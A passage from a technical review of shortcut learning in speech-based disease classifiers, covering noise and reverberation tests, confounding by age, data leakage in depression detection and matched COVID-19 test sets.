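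The correlation of −0.98 mainly shows that the layers between 9 and 12 behave almost linearly over this distance, so the reversal is weaker evidence about noise than it appears. If these layers respond roughly in proportion to a shift, adding any shift and subtracting it will have opposite effects. In a perfectly linear network, the correlation would be −1 for every direction, including those unrelated to noise.

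The team also compared the effects of noise and reverberation with random changes. They measured the angle between each change in the layer-12 representation and the direction in which the classifier's score for Alzheimer's disease increases most, then did the same for 100 random changes of equal length. In 44 of the 48 conditions (16 alterations applied to three kinds of audio), the angle for the real change fell outside the middle 95% of the random angles. Chance alone would produce only two or three such results.

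This rules out that noise scatters the representations evenly in all directions, which was never very plausible. Each HuBERT representation consists of 1,024 numbers, and with so many dimensions nearly all random directions lie almost at right angles to any given direction. The cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, in size, and the middle 95% of cosines fall between roughly −0.06 and 0.06. A change at 86 degrees to the classifier's direction has a cosine of about 0.07, so it would fall outside that range. A different microphone or a deeper voice would probably pass this test too, because real changes in sound affect some of the numbers together.

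Kopar and colleagues point out that the angles are not independent of the flips as evidence. A linear classifier's score depends directly on how far the representation moves along that direction, so the angles and the flips describe the same effect.

The directions of the changes are more revealing, because they differ between the two methods.

| Audio | Noise added to the sound | Noise shift added at layer 9 | Reverberation added to the sound | Reverberation shift added at layer 9 |
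|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's speech, full recording | Increasingly towards disease as the noise gets louder | Mostly disease to healthy | Mostly disease to healthy | Mostly disease to healthy |
| Non-speech | Mostly disease to healthy | Mostly disease to healthy | Mostly healthy to disease | Few changes, mostly healthy to disease |

Adding loud noise to a full recording moves the same frozen classifier towards "disease", but applying the average effect of that noise at layer 9 moves it towards "healthy". The shift at layer 9 evidently doesn't reproduce the effect of the noise, so the 42% doesn't measure how much of that effect passes through the layer. Kopar and colleagues conclude that removing one "acoustic" direction from the representations would not fix the problem, because the classifier's sensitivity is spread over many directions. The table supports that conclusion and gives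 no sign that the classifier follows a simple rule such as "noisy means ill".

### Do equal noise levels rule out a shortcut?

Above all, the team warns that equal noise levels in recordings of patients and controls do not prove that a classifier will withstand noise. The estimated SNR of the training recordings averaged 76.2 dB for controls and 78.5 dB for patients, a difference that was not significant. Yet noise changed more predictions than reverberation, even though reverberation did differ between the groups.

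They are right, and this matters to anyone who wants to use such a classifier in an ordinary clinic. But the same result makes it less likely that the classifier had learned noise level as a shortcut. If the noise was the same in both groups, something else must explain the flips, and an obvious explanation is that the classifier had never received recordings this noisy.

The SNR figures are doubtful because the estimates have standard deviations of about 30 to 34 dB, and the method behind them, WADA-SNR, has a known problem with extreme values. If the figures are accurate, the added noise was extremely unfamiliar to the classifier, since going from 76 dB to 20 dB, the mildest level of synthetic noise, multiplies the noise power by about 400,000.

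WADA-SNR computes one statistic from the amplitudes of all the samples in a recording, without locating pauses, and looks up the corresponding SNR in a table. *WADA SNR Estimation of Speech Signals in Python*, by the programmer johnmeade, provides a version whose table stops at 100 dB and which returns exactly 100 dB for any statistic beyond the end of the table. One user reported getting 100 dB for very noisy files, and johnmeade confirmed the fault and suggested dropping such results.

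Very quiet samples push the statistic up. According to the table in that code, a recording with a true SNR of 30 dB would come out as 100 dB if digital silence replaced only about one sample in forty. ADReSSo may be prone to this because noise removal makes pauses quieter. If two thirds of the controls' recordings had hit a ceiling of 100 dB and the rest averaged 29 dB, the mean would be 76 dB and the standard deviation 33.5, the figures Kopar and colleagues report. Such a ceiling would explain both the implausibly high averages and the wide spread, but the match doesn't prove that recordings hit it.

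A better reason to think that the noise was unfamiliar is that Luz and colleagues had removed steady background noise from the ADReSSo recordings, and Gaussian noise is steady. The experiment therefore added a kind of sound that they had tried to remove from all the training data. Their cleaning was not designed to remove reverberation, so the training recordings still had some natural differences in it. This may partly explain why added reverberation changed fewer labels.

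The evidence that the two groups' recordings were equally noisy is also weak. With groups of 79 and 87 people and such a large spread, the 2.3 dB difference has a margin of error of about ±10 dB, so the true difference could be as large as the 11.3 dB gap in UA-Speech. Among the test speakers, the patients' recordings measured 10 dB cleaner than the controls' (p = 0.073).

An average can also miss a difference that affects only some of the recordings. For example, *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* describes 16 controls whose files have a constant bit rate. A classifier could use that cue even if the group averages were identical. The silences in ADReSSo carry some label information, so the background probably contained something the classifier could learn, but the flip rates don't show whether it did.

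### Flips in a model that had no training on the corpus

A model that could not have learned a shortcut can help show how many flips occur without one. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* includes such a comparison, although its purpose was to study noise removal. Its researchers asked Kimi-Audio, a general-purpose model that accepts sound and text, to diagnose speakers without any training on the task. They gave it the 237 ADReSSo recordings and the ADReSS-M dataset, which contains the same recordings without the cleaning.

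Kimi-Audio's F1 scores were 0.69 for patients and 0.71 for controls on ADReSS-M, which has the original sound, and 0.73 and 0.54 on ADReSSo, which has the cleaned version. With 122 patients and 115 controls, these scores imply that the model labelled 107 people as having Alzheimer's disease from the original recordings and 175 from the cleaned ones. At least 68 of the 237 labels (29%) must therefore have changed.

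The model had not been trained on these recordings, so it could not have learned from them to link a background with a diagnosis. Yet changing the background altered more than a quarter of its answers, nearly all in one direction if the true flip rate is close to the minimum. The comparison is imperfect because Kimi-Audio's diagnostic accuracy was mediocre, and low-confidence answers flip more easily. The cleaning also affected the volume and possibly the voices. Still, the result shows that a large, one-sided flip rate is possible without a learned link between noise and diagnosis.

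The same study found a similar weakness in trained classifiers. The team cleaned the noisy Pitt recordings with each of five noise-removal programs, trained a classifier on each cleaned version and tested it on Lu, the separate English collection. For all five programs, the classifier did better on Lu recordings cleaned with the same program than on the originals. Cleaning the training data of both groups had made the classifiers depend on cleaned speech.

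### What the echo suggests

Reverberation changed fewer labels than noise did in the ADReSSo experiment, but the direction of its effect more strongly suggests a shortcut. Kopar and colleagues measured reverberation with SRMR, a score based on how quickly the loudness of speech rises and falls. More echo usually lowers the score. In the training data, patients averaged 8.10 and controls 5.90, so the patients' recordings apparently had less echo.

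If a classifier has learned to associate less echo with Alzheimer's disease, adding echo should make it more likely to label a recording "healthy". For both the participants' speech and the full recordings, most of the labels that changed did go from disease to healthy.

Another explanation is that echo fills short pauses, which would make patients seem healthier if the classifier uses hesitation as a sign of dementia. The difference in SRMR may also come partly from how patients talk, because the score depends on speech rhythm. In the non-speech parts, the added echo mostly changed labels in the opposite direction, but SRMR means little where there is no speech, and those labels came from a separate classifier.

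The official test speakers allow a more direct check without adding any echo. Among them, the difference between patients and controls disappears or even reverses, with an average SRMR of 5.77 for patients and 6.88 for controls. A classifier that relied heavily on the difference in the training data should make more mistakes on these speakers, particularly on patients with echoey recordings and controls with dry ones.

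## When a changed prediction shows reliance on noise

A classifier may change its answer when the noise changes because it learned to treat the noise as a sign of the disease. But the noise may also have covered the voice, or the training recordings may have contained nothing like it. To show that a classifier's accuracy depends on the noise, researchers need evidence for six claims:

1. The noise differs between the patients' and the controls' training recordings.
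2. The model's internal representation contains information about the noise.
3. The output changes when researchers change only the noise.
4. The change leaves the signs of the disease intact.
5. The output moves towards the group whose training recordings had that noise.
6. Accuracy falls when researchers break the link between the noise and the diagnosis.

A difference in noise between groups and a classifier's sensitivity to noise can each occur without the other. *X-Vectors*, a study of early Parkinson's disease, recorded its main participants in hospital consultation rooms and some additional controls in quiet rooms at home or at the office, with the same devices. The background sound may therefore differ between the groups, but a classifier would not necessarily use the difference. In the ADReSSo experiment, added noise changed many predicted labels, although the measured noise level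 did not differ significantly between the groups.

The table shows which claims each kind of test can support.

| Claim | Predicting the diagnosis from silence | Adding noise to a trained classifier's test recordings | Planting noise in one group, then removing it | Planting noise, then swapping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise differs between groups | Yes, if no speech or breathing remains | No | Yes, by design | Yes, by design |
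| Model represents the noise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output changes with the noise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signs of disease stay intact | No | Often doubtful | Mostly | Mostly |
| Output moves towards the linked group | No | Only if the link is known | Only with error rates for each group | Yes |
| Accuracy falls without the link | No | No | Yes, unless clean speech is unfamiliar | Yes |

The two columns on planted noise apply only to classifiers trained on the altered recordings.

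### Information that a model holds but does not use

If the output changes when only the noise changes, the representation must contain information about the noise. But a representation can contain this information without it affecting the output. Kopar and colleagues could predict the noise level from every layer of HuBERT. With whole recordings, they predicted it more accurately than they predicted scores on a standard test of memory and thinking. However, HuBERT learned its representations from unlabelled speech, so they contained this information before the team trained a classifier to predict the diagnosis, and the classifier could have given it no weight.

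Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, measured how much the information a network encodes can differ from the information it uses. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and gave each network a second output that predicted the patient's age. They made a network encode more or less information about age by strengthening or reversing the training signal from this output. In one set of training images, patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without it. In another, the ages were balanced.

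They then compared networks from which age could be predicted about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on the balanced images and by 47% in those trained on the unbalanced images. Both groups contained nearly the same amount of information about age, so measuring that amount could not have shown which networks were using the information.

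### A causal graph for fake speech

The most explicit attempt to distinguish a shortcut from ordinary trouble with unfamiliar audio comes from research on fake speech. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Santiago Rubio and colleagues, July 2026) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

A recording is genuine if a human vocal tract produced it and fake if a speech synthesis program did. The source affects the sound in two ways. A synthesis program leaves intrinsic traces, such as errors in the phase of the sound waves, and its developers make incidental choices, such as how much silence to leave at the ends or how loud to make the file. The transmission channel also affects the sound, but it is unrelated to whether the speech is genuine. The detector computes a representation from the resulting waveform,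 then uses it to produce an answer.

An ideal detector would respond only to the intrinsic traces. Writing Z for these traces, C for the incidental choices and R for the detector's representation, Rubio and colleagues define a shortcut by two conditions:

- C is statistically related to the label in the training data.
- R still depends on C once Z is known.

These conditions cover how the groups differ and what information the representation contains. They don't establish reliance by themselves, because a network can contain information without using it much, as Brown and colleagues found. Rubio and colleagues therefore also alter test recordings and measure how much worse the detector performs.

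One argument is that editing a finished recording can't change the traces synthesis left in it, but can hide them. Cutting out a band of frequencies may remove the traces in that band, and loud noise may cover them. If performance then drops, the detector could have lost either a shortcut or legitimate evidence. Adding silence before or after the speech leaves the speech intact, so a drop is better evidence of a shortcut.

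In the main experiment, they added four seconds of digital silence or white noise to recordings from ASVspoof 2019, either to the fakes only or to every recording. They kept the decision threshold fixed and measured a detection cost that combines accepted fakes with rejected genuine recordings (lower is better). The costs below are calculated from their reported original costs and relative changes, so those for the detector without trimming are approximate.

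| Test recordings | Detector trained without trimming silences | Detector trained with some silences trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| Silence added before the fakes | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Silence added before all recordings | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Frequencies below 2 kHz removed from the fakes | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Frequencies below 2 kHz removed from all recordings | 0.14 | 1.83 |

For the detector without trimming, adding silence to the fakes raised the cost by more than 60 times its original value. The genuine recordings and the threshold were unchanged, so the whole increase came from fakes that now passed as genuine. Müller and colleagues had found that genuine recordings in this dataset have longer silences, so a detector that used silence length as a shortcut would be expected to err in this direction.

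The relative increase is misleadingly large, though, because the original cost was so close to zero. Another detector, built on a frozen speech model, also ended up with a cost of about 0.26, but its relative increase was only 1.4 because it started at 0.109.

Rubio and colleagues conclude that trimming silences during training freed detectors from the shortcut completely. The fakes-only result doesn't support this, because the cost still rose by about half. When they added silence to every recording, more fakes passed as genuine, but fewer genuine recordings were rejected, and the cost fell slightly. Silence was still pushing the detector towards "genuine", and the effects on the two classes largely cancelled out. (This detector's training also included echo, noise and simulated codecs, so trimming may not account for the whole difference between the two.)

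Removing low frequencies made every detector perform worse, so they attribute the damage to the loss of intrinsic traces. But for the detector trained with trimming, filtering only the fakes improved the cost metric. The damage occurred because this detector rejected genuine recordings once they were filtered, so the filtering seems to have made real speech resemble fake speech. Their general warning still holds, because neither explanation involves a shortcut.

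For comparison, they tested a mobile phone codec, which compresses genuine and fake speech alike. The codec increased the cost by similar proportions with and without trimming (68% and 81%). They take this as typical of unfamiliar audio, which should harm all detectors to a similar degree, whereas removing a shortcut should mostly harm the detectors that learned it.

### When silence is a symptom

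We can apply this graph to a clinical classifier by replacing the source of the recording with the disease, the traces of synthesis with changes in the voice, and the incidental choices with the room and microphone. But two assumptions no longer hold.

Rubio and colleagues assume that an alteration can change an artefact or hide a real cue. When a classifier is detecting disease, an alteration can also imitate a symptom. Four seconds of added silence could be mistaken for hesitation, a sign of dementia. Hiss can make a healthy voice measure as hoarse, which probably explains many of the false alarms in the laryngeal cancer study by Paterson and colleagues. Either alteration would move the output towards "disease" even if the classifier had learned only valid signs.

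The graph also has no arrow from the room to the voice. *Lombard’s effect’s implication in intensity, fundamental frequency and stability on the voice* describes how people speak louder when noise stops them from hearing themselves clearly. Clinicians have used this effect to help people with Parkinson's disease speak louder. A noisy clinic can therefore change both the background noise in a recording and how quietly the patient speaks, which is a symptom of the disease.

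A better test of dementia classifiers would keep every pause at its original length and replace only the background sound in it. This would remove any breathing and might leave audible joins. To check whether those side effects change the predictions, researchers could also use background from another recording in the same diagnostic group. If the predicted labels change only with background from the other group, the joins and missing breaths are not the cause.

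### A quiet voice in an ordinary room

People with Parkinson's disease often speak more quietly than healthy people. The review *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum* lists reduced loudness among the most widely reported features of their speech. Fox and Ramig (1997), in *Vocal Sound Pressure Level and Self-Perception of Speech and Voice*, compared 30 patients with 14 healthy people and found that the patients' voices were 2 to 4 dB quieter at 30 centimetres. If both groups spoke in the same room, at the same distance from the same microphone and with the same background noise, the patients' SNR would also be 2 to 4 dB lower.

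That difference comes from the disease, but SNR is still an unreliable way to detect the disease. Sitting 42 centimetres from the microphone instead of 30 lowers SNR by about 3 dB if there is little echo, and an open window can easily lower it more. Other people have quiet voices too. In *Characterizing the Speech Breathing Kinematics of Older Adults With Presbyphonia*, people with an age-related weakness of the voice spoke 8.9 dB more quietly than controls, but the controls came from another study, so some of the gap may come from differences in measurement.

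Patients are also not always clearly quieter than controls. Senthinathan, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Loudness perception deficits during altered and absent auditory feedback in Parkinson's disease*, studied 26 patients who all had some degree of soft voice. Without background noise, the patients averaged 71.5 dB and the controls 72.7 dB, a difference that was not significant. These averages include attempts to speak two or four times as loudly as normal and as loudly as possible, so they may understate the difference in everyday speech. The patient group also had many more men than the control group.

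SNR combines the level of the voice, which is a symptom, with the level of the noise, which depends on the room. A classifier that learns to use SNR may do well in the room where the researchers recorded everyone, then make mistakes in a noisier one. Unless the noise level is the same wherever people use the classifier, SNR has no dependable link to the disease and should count as a shortcut rather than a symptom.

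To find out which part of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) a classifier uses, a team could make two copies of each recording, lowering the voice by 3 dB in one and raising the noise by 3 dB in the other, and changing nothing else. A classifier that uses the level of the voice should respond only to the first copy, while one that uses SNR should respond to both.

This test is impossible if the software equalises the volume of every recording. In the notation of speech s and noise n, the copies are

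s/1.41 + n and s + 1.41n

The second recording is exactly 1.41 times the first, so the two become identical when set to the same volume. The classifier can then measure how loudly the person spoke only through SNR or other differences between soft and loud voices.

Automatic gain control causes a related problem. If a patient speaks 3 dB more quietly and the recorder raises the gain to compensate, the background also becomes 3 dB louder. A classifier could then predict the diagnosis from the background noise in the pauses, even if every recording used the same room and equipment. In *Automatic speech analysis combined with machine learning reliably predicts the motor state*, the researchers placed a headset microphone 5 centimetres from the lips and left the gain unchanged between sessions, which avoids this problem.

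Long pauses can also make the background more prominent. *Distinct patterns of speech disorder in early-onset and late-onset de-novo Parkinson’s disease* reports longer pauses in newly diagnosed patients than in controls. If pauses take up 40% of a patient's recording and 20% of a control's, the background has twice as much weight in the patient's averaged features. A classifier could then use room hum to measure how much someone pauses. Changing the hum would change its output, even though it had learned to detect a symptom. To check for this, researchers would need to vary pause length and background type separately.

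### Leaving out one group from one clinic

Researchers can avoid imitating a symptom by changing which recordings they train on instead of altering the recordings. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) developed a test of this kind for cancer classifiers trained on tissue images from several medical centres.

In a speech study, researchers would first train a classifier without any recordings from clinic A and test it on patients and controls from that clinic. They would then add the clinic's controls, but not its patients, to the training data, retrain the classifier, and repeat the test on the same people. If the classifier has learned to associate the clinic's background noise with health, it should now miss more of the clinic's patients, even though it has trained on recordings from that clinic.

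Kheiri and colleagues summarise the result as

signal = (change in error rate for the excluded group) − (average change for the included groups)

Suppose the classifier first gets 20% of the clinic's patients and 20% of its controls wrong. After the controls are added to the training data, it gets 50% of the patients and 10% of the controls wrong. The signal is (0.50 − 0.20) − (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.40. It can range from −2 to 2.

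A positive result doesn't necessarily mean the classifier relies on background noise, because adding controls also makes the training data less balanced. This could lead the classifier to label more people healthy at every clinic. The team can check whether the classifier also misses more patients from other clinics, or remove an equal number of controls from those clinics to keep the balance the same.

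The test requires patients and controls from the same clinic, so it couldn't have helped in the schizophrenia study by Jelić and colleagues, where no site had both. It also uses newly trained classifiers, so it measures how readily a method learns a link with the clinic, not whether an existing classifier relies on such a link.

### Modelling the scores

When silence pushed both genuine and fake recordings towards "genuine", the overall cost hardly changed. A team can detect such movements by looking at the scores on which the labels depend. Shim and colleagues did this for the fake-speech detectors in their swapped-noise experiments, using a regression:

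score = μ + d·y + β₁Δ₁ + β₀Δ₀ + ε

Here y is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for fake speech, μ is the average score for unaltered fakes, and d is the normal gap between the two classes. Δ₁ is 1 if a test recording was treated differently from the genuine training recordings, and 0 if it was treated the same way. Δ₀ makes the same comparison with the fake training recordings. The term ε is the variation the model does not explain.

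If the noise is on genuine speech in both training and testing, the gap between the average scores is d + β₀ − β₁. If the noise moves to the fakes for the test, the gap is d + β₁ − β₀. In the reported results, β₁ = −β₀, so the gaps are d + 2β₀ and d − 2β₀.

For the Gaussian mixture model with white noise, d was 0.120 and β was 0.533. The gap was about 1.19 with the original link and −0.95 after the swap, which means that fakes scored higher on average than genuine speech after the swap. With loudness normalisation, β was 0.002, and the swap changed the gap only from about 0.81 to 0.80. In a clinical study, the labels would be "patient" and "control" instead of "genuine" and "fake".

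The equal error rate doesn't change when scores shift equally for both groups, because researchers choose a new threshold each time they calculate it. A hospital with a fixed threshold would notice the shift, since more people would test positive. The scores could reveal it too, but Shim and colleagues standardised them separately for each combination of training and test data, which removed the shift. A clinical team should instead put all the scores on the scale of the unaltered recordings.

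The regression is also a rough summary. If the unexplained variation follows a bell curve, the regression estimates imply an error rate of more than 20% for the Gaussian mixture model with matching white noise, but the actual rate was at most 0.01%. The coefficients are useful for judging the direction of a change, but not for predicting how many people a classifier would get wrong.

Sahidullah and colleagues extended the method to unaltered recordings, using a mixed-effects model with separate offsets for each speaker and each type of fake. The speaker offsets account for similarities between recordings of the same person. They would matter a great deal in UA-Speech, where a regression without them would treat more than 20,000 utterances from 28 people as independent observations.

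They also trained a simple "nuisance classifier" on the estimated SNR alone. It distinguished genuine from fake speech with an error rate of 34%, so noise level carried some information about the label. But AASIST's scores were only weakly related to noise level, so the detector apparently made little use of that information.

The same analysis is harder to interpret in a clinic, because the patients with the lowest SNR may also have the softest voices and the most advanced disease. If a classifier gives higher disease scores to noisier recordings among people with Parkinson's disease, it may be using noise, or it may be responding to signs of more severe disease in their speech.

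### When the prediction doesn't change

A classifier that gives the same answers after an alteration may still be relying on the recording conditions. The team may have changed the wrong property, for example by adding noise when the classifier was using echo, or made too small a change. If a recording already has an SNR of 10 dB, adding noise at an SNR of 20 dB raises the total noise by only 0.4 dB.

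Two cues can also substitute for each other. Suppose the patients' clinic has both a hum and an echo, and the controls' office has neither. A classifier computes

score = 3 × hum + 3 × echo − 2

where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a positive score means "patient". Recordings from the clinic score 4. Removing the hum lowers the score to 1, and so does removing the echo, so the label stays the same each time. Only removing both changes it. A team that tested each cue separately and counted changed labels would conclude that neither mattered, while the scores would show that both did. Adding the hum to a control's recording would also expose the problem, because the score would rise from −2 to 1.

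Sahidullah and colleagues applied one alteration at a time, which they list as a limitation, since real recordings differ in microphone, echo, noise and compression at once.

With few speakers, finding no changed labels is only weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on noise. If noise changed no labels for TORGO's 15 speakers, it could still change the labels of up to 18% of similar speakers, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 28 speakers in UA-Speech, the limit is 10%. Testing more utterances from the same speakers would do little to lower these limits.

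A result just short of statistical significance also does not mean that there is no shortcut. Brown and colleagues tested whether versions of a network that contained more information about age were also more unfair. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.22 (p = 0.016), which they counted as a shortcut. For acne in a skin-disease classifier, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.18 (p = 0.07), but they concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause.

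The X-ray study included a good check that its test could find a shortcut. Removing X-rays from the training data to strengthen the link between age and fluid raised the correlation to 0.67, and balancing the ages made it no longer significant. A speech team could do the same by adding noise of a known strength to one group's training recordings and running its test on the resulting classifier. If the test misses this shortcut with the same number of speakers, a null result for the original classifier is very little evidence that it doesn't rely on noise.

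## False accuracy that noise tests do not detect

Suppose a team records patients with an average age of 72 and controls with an average age of 45, all in one room with one microphone. Because voices change with age, a classifier could score well by estimating age, without learning anything about the disease. It would still pass every noise test. The background noise in the pauses wouldn't reveal the diagnosis, and swapping the noise between the groups wouldn't change the classifier's accuracy. A speaker-independent split wouldn't expose the problem either, since the new patients would also be older than the new controls.

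### Older patients, younger controls

Those are roughly the ages in the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection of 833 people from five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) used it to train a large neural network to detect Parkinson's disease from spectrograms of 106 patients and 147 controls. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression that used only each person's age. The regression had an AUC of 0.875 and the network had 0.843, a difference that could be due to chance.

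AUC compares every patient with every control, so it often compares someone in their seventies with someone much younger. Shukla and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only people aged 60 to 80, which reduced the average age gap from 27.5 years to 1.4.

| People tested | Number | AUC of the network | AUC of age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with known age | 252 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
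| Aged 60 to 80 | 129 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| Aged 60 to 80, network retrained on this group | 129 | 0.798 | 0.555 |
| Aged 60 to 80, United States only | 84 | 0.726 | not reported |
| 28 US pairs matched on age and sex | 56 | 0.760 | 0.504 |

The network evidently learned something besides age. Part of what it learned may be the recording site, because all 62 Canadians in the Parkinson's data were patients. This is the only part of the problem that a noise test might detect. Shukla and colleagues consider the US-only score of 0.726 the least confounded, but with 39 patients and 45 controls its margin of error is about ±0.11, so it is unclear whether leaving out the Canadians made any difference.

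For dementia, age alone scored 0.905 and the network scored 0.895. The dementia result isn't independent confirmation, because the controls were the same people. Only two US dementia patients were between 60 and 80, too few to estimate how well the network performs independently of age and country.

Unlike ventilator noise, age does predict Parkinson's disease. But a doctor already knows the patient's age, and a classifier that only estimates age can't tell which 70-year-olds have the disease. Testing how well demographic data alone predicts the disease takes very little work, but none of the 13 published studies of Parkinson's detection from voice that Shukla and colleagues examined reported this. Only seven gave the ages of both patients and controls.

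### The same people in training and testing

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into the training data, often because the same people are in both. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured its effect using DAIC-WOZ, the collection of depression interviews, after removing the interviewer's speech and the silences. They compared two training sets, testing on the same 714 segments of speech from 38 people each time. The first training set had 5,117 segments from other people. For the second, they replaced 714 of those with segments from the 38 test speakers that were not in the test set.

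A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 classifier labelled 58.7% of the test segments correctly after the first kind of training and 97.7% after the second. About 70% of the 189 participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" may have scored higher than 58.7%.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the models were recognising voices, but the models may also have been recognising the recording session. Each participant gave only one interview, so the training and test segments from the same person shared a background and a microphone position as well as a voice. Cutting out the silences doesn't remove noise that continues under the speech.

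In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues checked 25 studies of depression detection for leakage and concluded that 12 had leaked or were at high risk of it. Some cases are clear, such as published code that puts the same speakers in both the training and evaluation sets, but others are guesswork. They flagged two studies because the training and validation curves were suspiciously similar, although one of them had scored slightly below chance.

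They summarise each result with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Their figures average 0.57 for the 12 flagged studies and 0.56 for the other 13, so the two groups reported about the same results. The comparison mixes different methods and datasets, but it gives no sign that the leakage they identified explains the high scores in this literature.

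Small datasets may explain more of the false accuracy. Twenty of the 25 studies used DAIC-WOZ, and only one reported results for more than one random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In their own experiment, Sha and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 across 50 seeds. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no random starting state, so the whole range must come from how people were split between the training and test sets, and a high accuracy from a single seed may be due to a lucky split.

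This experiment used real depression labels, although the abstract presents it as showing that strong results can appear without any real signal. The researchers cut each person's recording of a read passage in two, trained on the first halves and tested on the second halves. When the same people could be in both sets, J rose from 0.11 to 0.28, while accuracy rose only from 0.65 to 0.67. This shows that leakage inflates scores, but the voices may still have contained signs of depression. To show inflation without a signal, the researchers could have first shuffled the diagnoses among the participants. Any score reliably above chance would then have come from leakage.

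Sha and colleagues also searched for depression in Bridge2AI, where about 100 of some 775 people had questionnaire scores indicating it. With no speaker in both the training and test sets, their four kinds of model had average J values between 0.00 and 0.08. They report no reliable evidence that mental disorders can be detected from audio. A better system might still detect depression in the same voices, because the team had only precomputed features, not the raw recordings, and didn't tune the models. The clinics had also recruited people with voice and neurological disorders, which could hide subtler effects of depression.

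### Questions that reveal the answer

A transcript contains no recording noise, but the interviewer's words can still reveal the participant's label. In DAIC-WOZ, an animated interviewer called Ellie speaks to participants, and a person in another room chooses what she says from 191 set prompts. Burdisso and colleagues, in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained text models on only Ellie's side of the conversation. A graph-based model reached an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.85 when trained on the participants' words. Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, scored 0.84 and 0.72 respectively.

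The graph-based model relied mostly on questions about mental health in the second half of the interview. If participants said they had been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asked how long ago and whether they still went to therapy. These follow-up questions therefore revealed that the participant had reported a diagnosis. Longformer still scored 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's prompts, but 0.60 with only the first half.

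These scores come from the same 35 interviews that Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) used to choose the models' best settings in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. On the official test set, the graph-based model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on Ellie's prompts and from 0.85 to 0.59 on the participants' words. Longformer scored 0.53 on the prompts and 0.68 on the participants' words. So the prompts do contain a shortcut, but it's much less dependable than it appeared from the original scores.

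The largest effect was in ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews, where Longformer scored 0.98 using the interviewers' side and 0.79 using the participants'. ANDROIDS has no manual transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues treated everything outside the participants' turns as the interviewer and ran speech recognition on it. They did the same for E-DAIC, the extended version of DAIC-WOZ, and one of the transcripts attributes "Thanks for watching!" to the interviewer. The software probably produced that phrase from a pause or a noise. If such errors are more common in one group's recordings, background noise can reveal the diagnosis even to a model that only reads text. This might account for part of the 0.98, particularly as the Italian interviewers were told to say very little.

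### Matching people by symptoms

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that software can detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of them gave an AUC or F1 score above 0.90. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) tested this claim on 67,842 people in England who had taken PCR tests, 23,514 of whom were positive. With a random split of the participants, the best model had an AUC of 0.846 from a single spoken sentence.

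They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched on age, gender, symptoms and how they had joined the study. The AUC on this set was 0.619, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing had disappeared. Matching the training set in the same way raised the AUC only to 0.635.

The false accuracy probably comes from how participants were recruited. Many of Coppock and colleagues' participants had taken a test because they felt ill, while others came from a survey of randomly chosen people. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66 in this sample, but they estimate it at 0.15 for a general population in which 2% are infected. A classifier that recognises when someone sounds ill would therefore do much better on this sample than on the public.

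The researchers removed the silent sections before training this model, so its score of 0.846 could not have come from the pauses. Background noise remained in the speech, and they suspect that the last score, 0.619, partly reflects the recording environment or symptoms that people didn't report. Their attempts to check this were inconclusive.

Because COVID-19 causes coughing, matching on symptoms removes some valid evidence along with the bias. Coppock and colleagues argue that matching is still the right comparison because people can report a cough without a recording. In a test set built to resemble the general population, a classifier using symptoms and demographic data had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for audio. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.787, so the recordings added a little.

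### Testing on another corpus

Testing a classifier on a second corpus can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to look for, because a classifier that depends on something peculiar to its training corpus should do worse on another. But it may also do worse for other reasons.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, trained models on three of four corpora and tested them on the fourth, holding out each in turn. One corpus was Pitt, and they describe the other three as Mandarin. A model that used only transcripts had an AUC of 0.968 on the Chou corpus, 0.739 on Pitt and 0.520 on NCMMSC, which mixes picture descriptions, conversations and a fluency test. A model that used wav2vec 2.0 features also failed on NCMMSC, with an AUC of 0.462.

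Because the transcript model failed as well as the audio model, the mixture of tasks is a more likely explanation than the recording conditions, unless noise spoiled the transcripts. NCMMSC may also be difficult for any model. Lu and colleagues can't rule this out because they give no score for a model trained and tested on NCMMSC alone.

They also report that 59 of 70 speech and language measures were higher in people with cognitive impairment than in controls in some corpora and lower in others. For example, people with cognitive impairment had more silence than controls in three corpora and less in NCMMSC. But the count includes every change of direction, however small. A measure unrelated to the disease would be higher or lower at random in each corpus, so it would go the same way in all four only one time in eight. About 61 of 70 such measures would therefore change direction. The count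 of 59 is what one would expect if most of the measures carried little information, and it doesn't show that real symptoms reverse.

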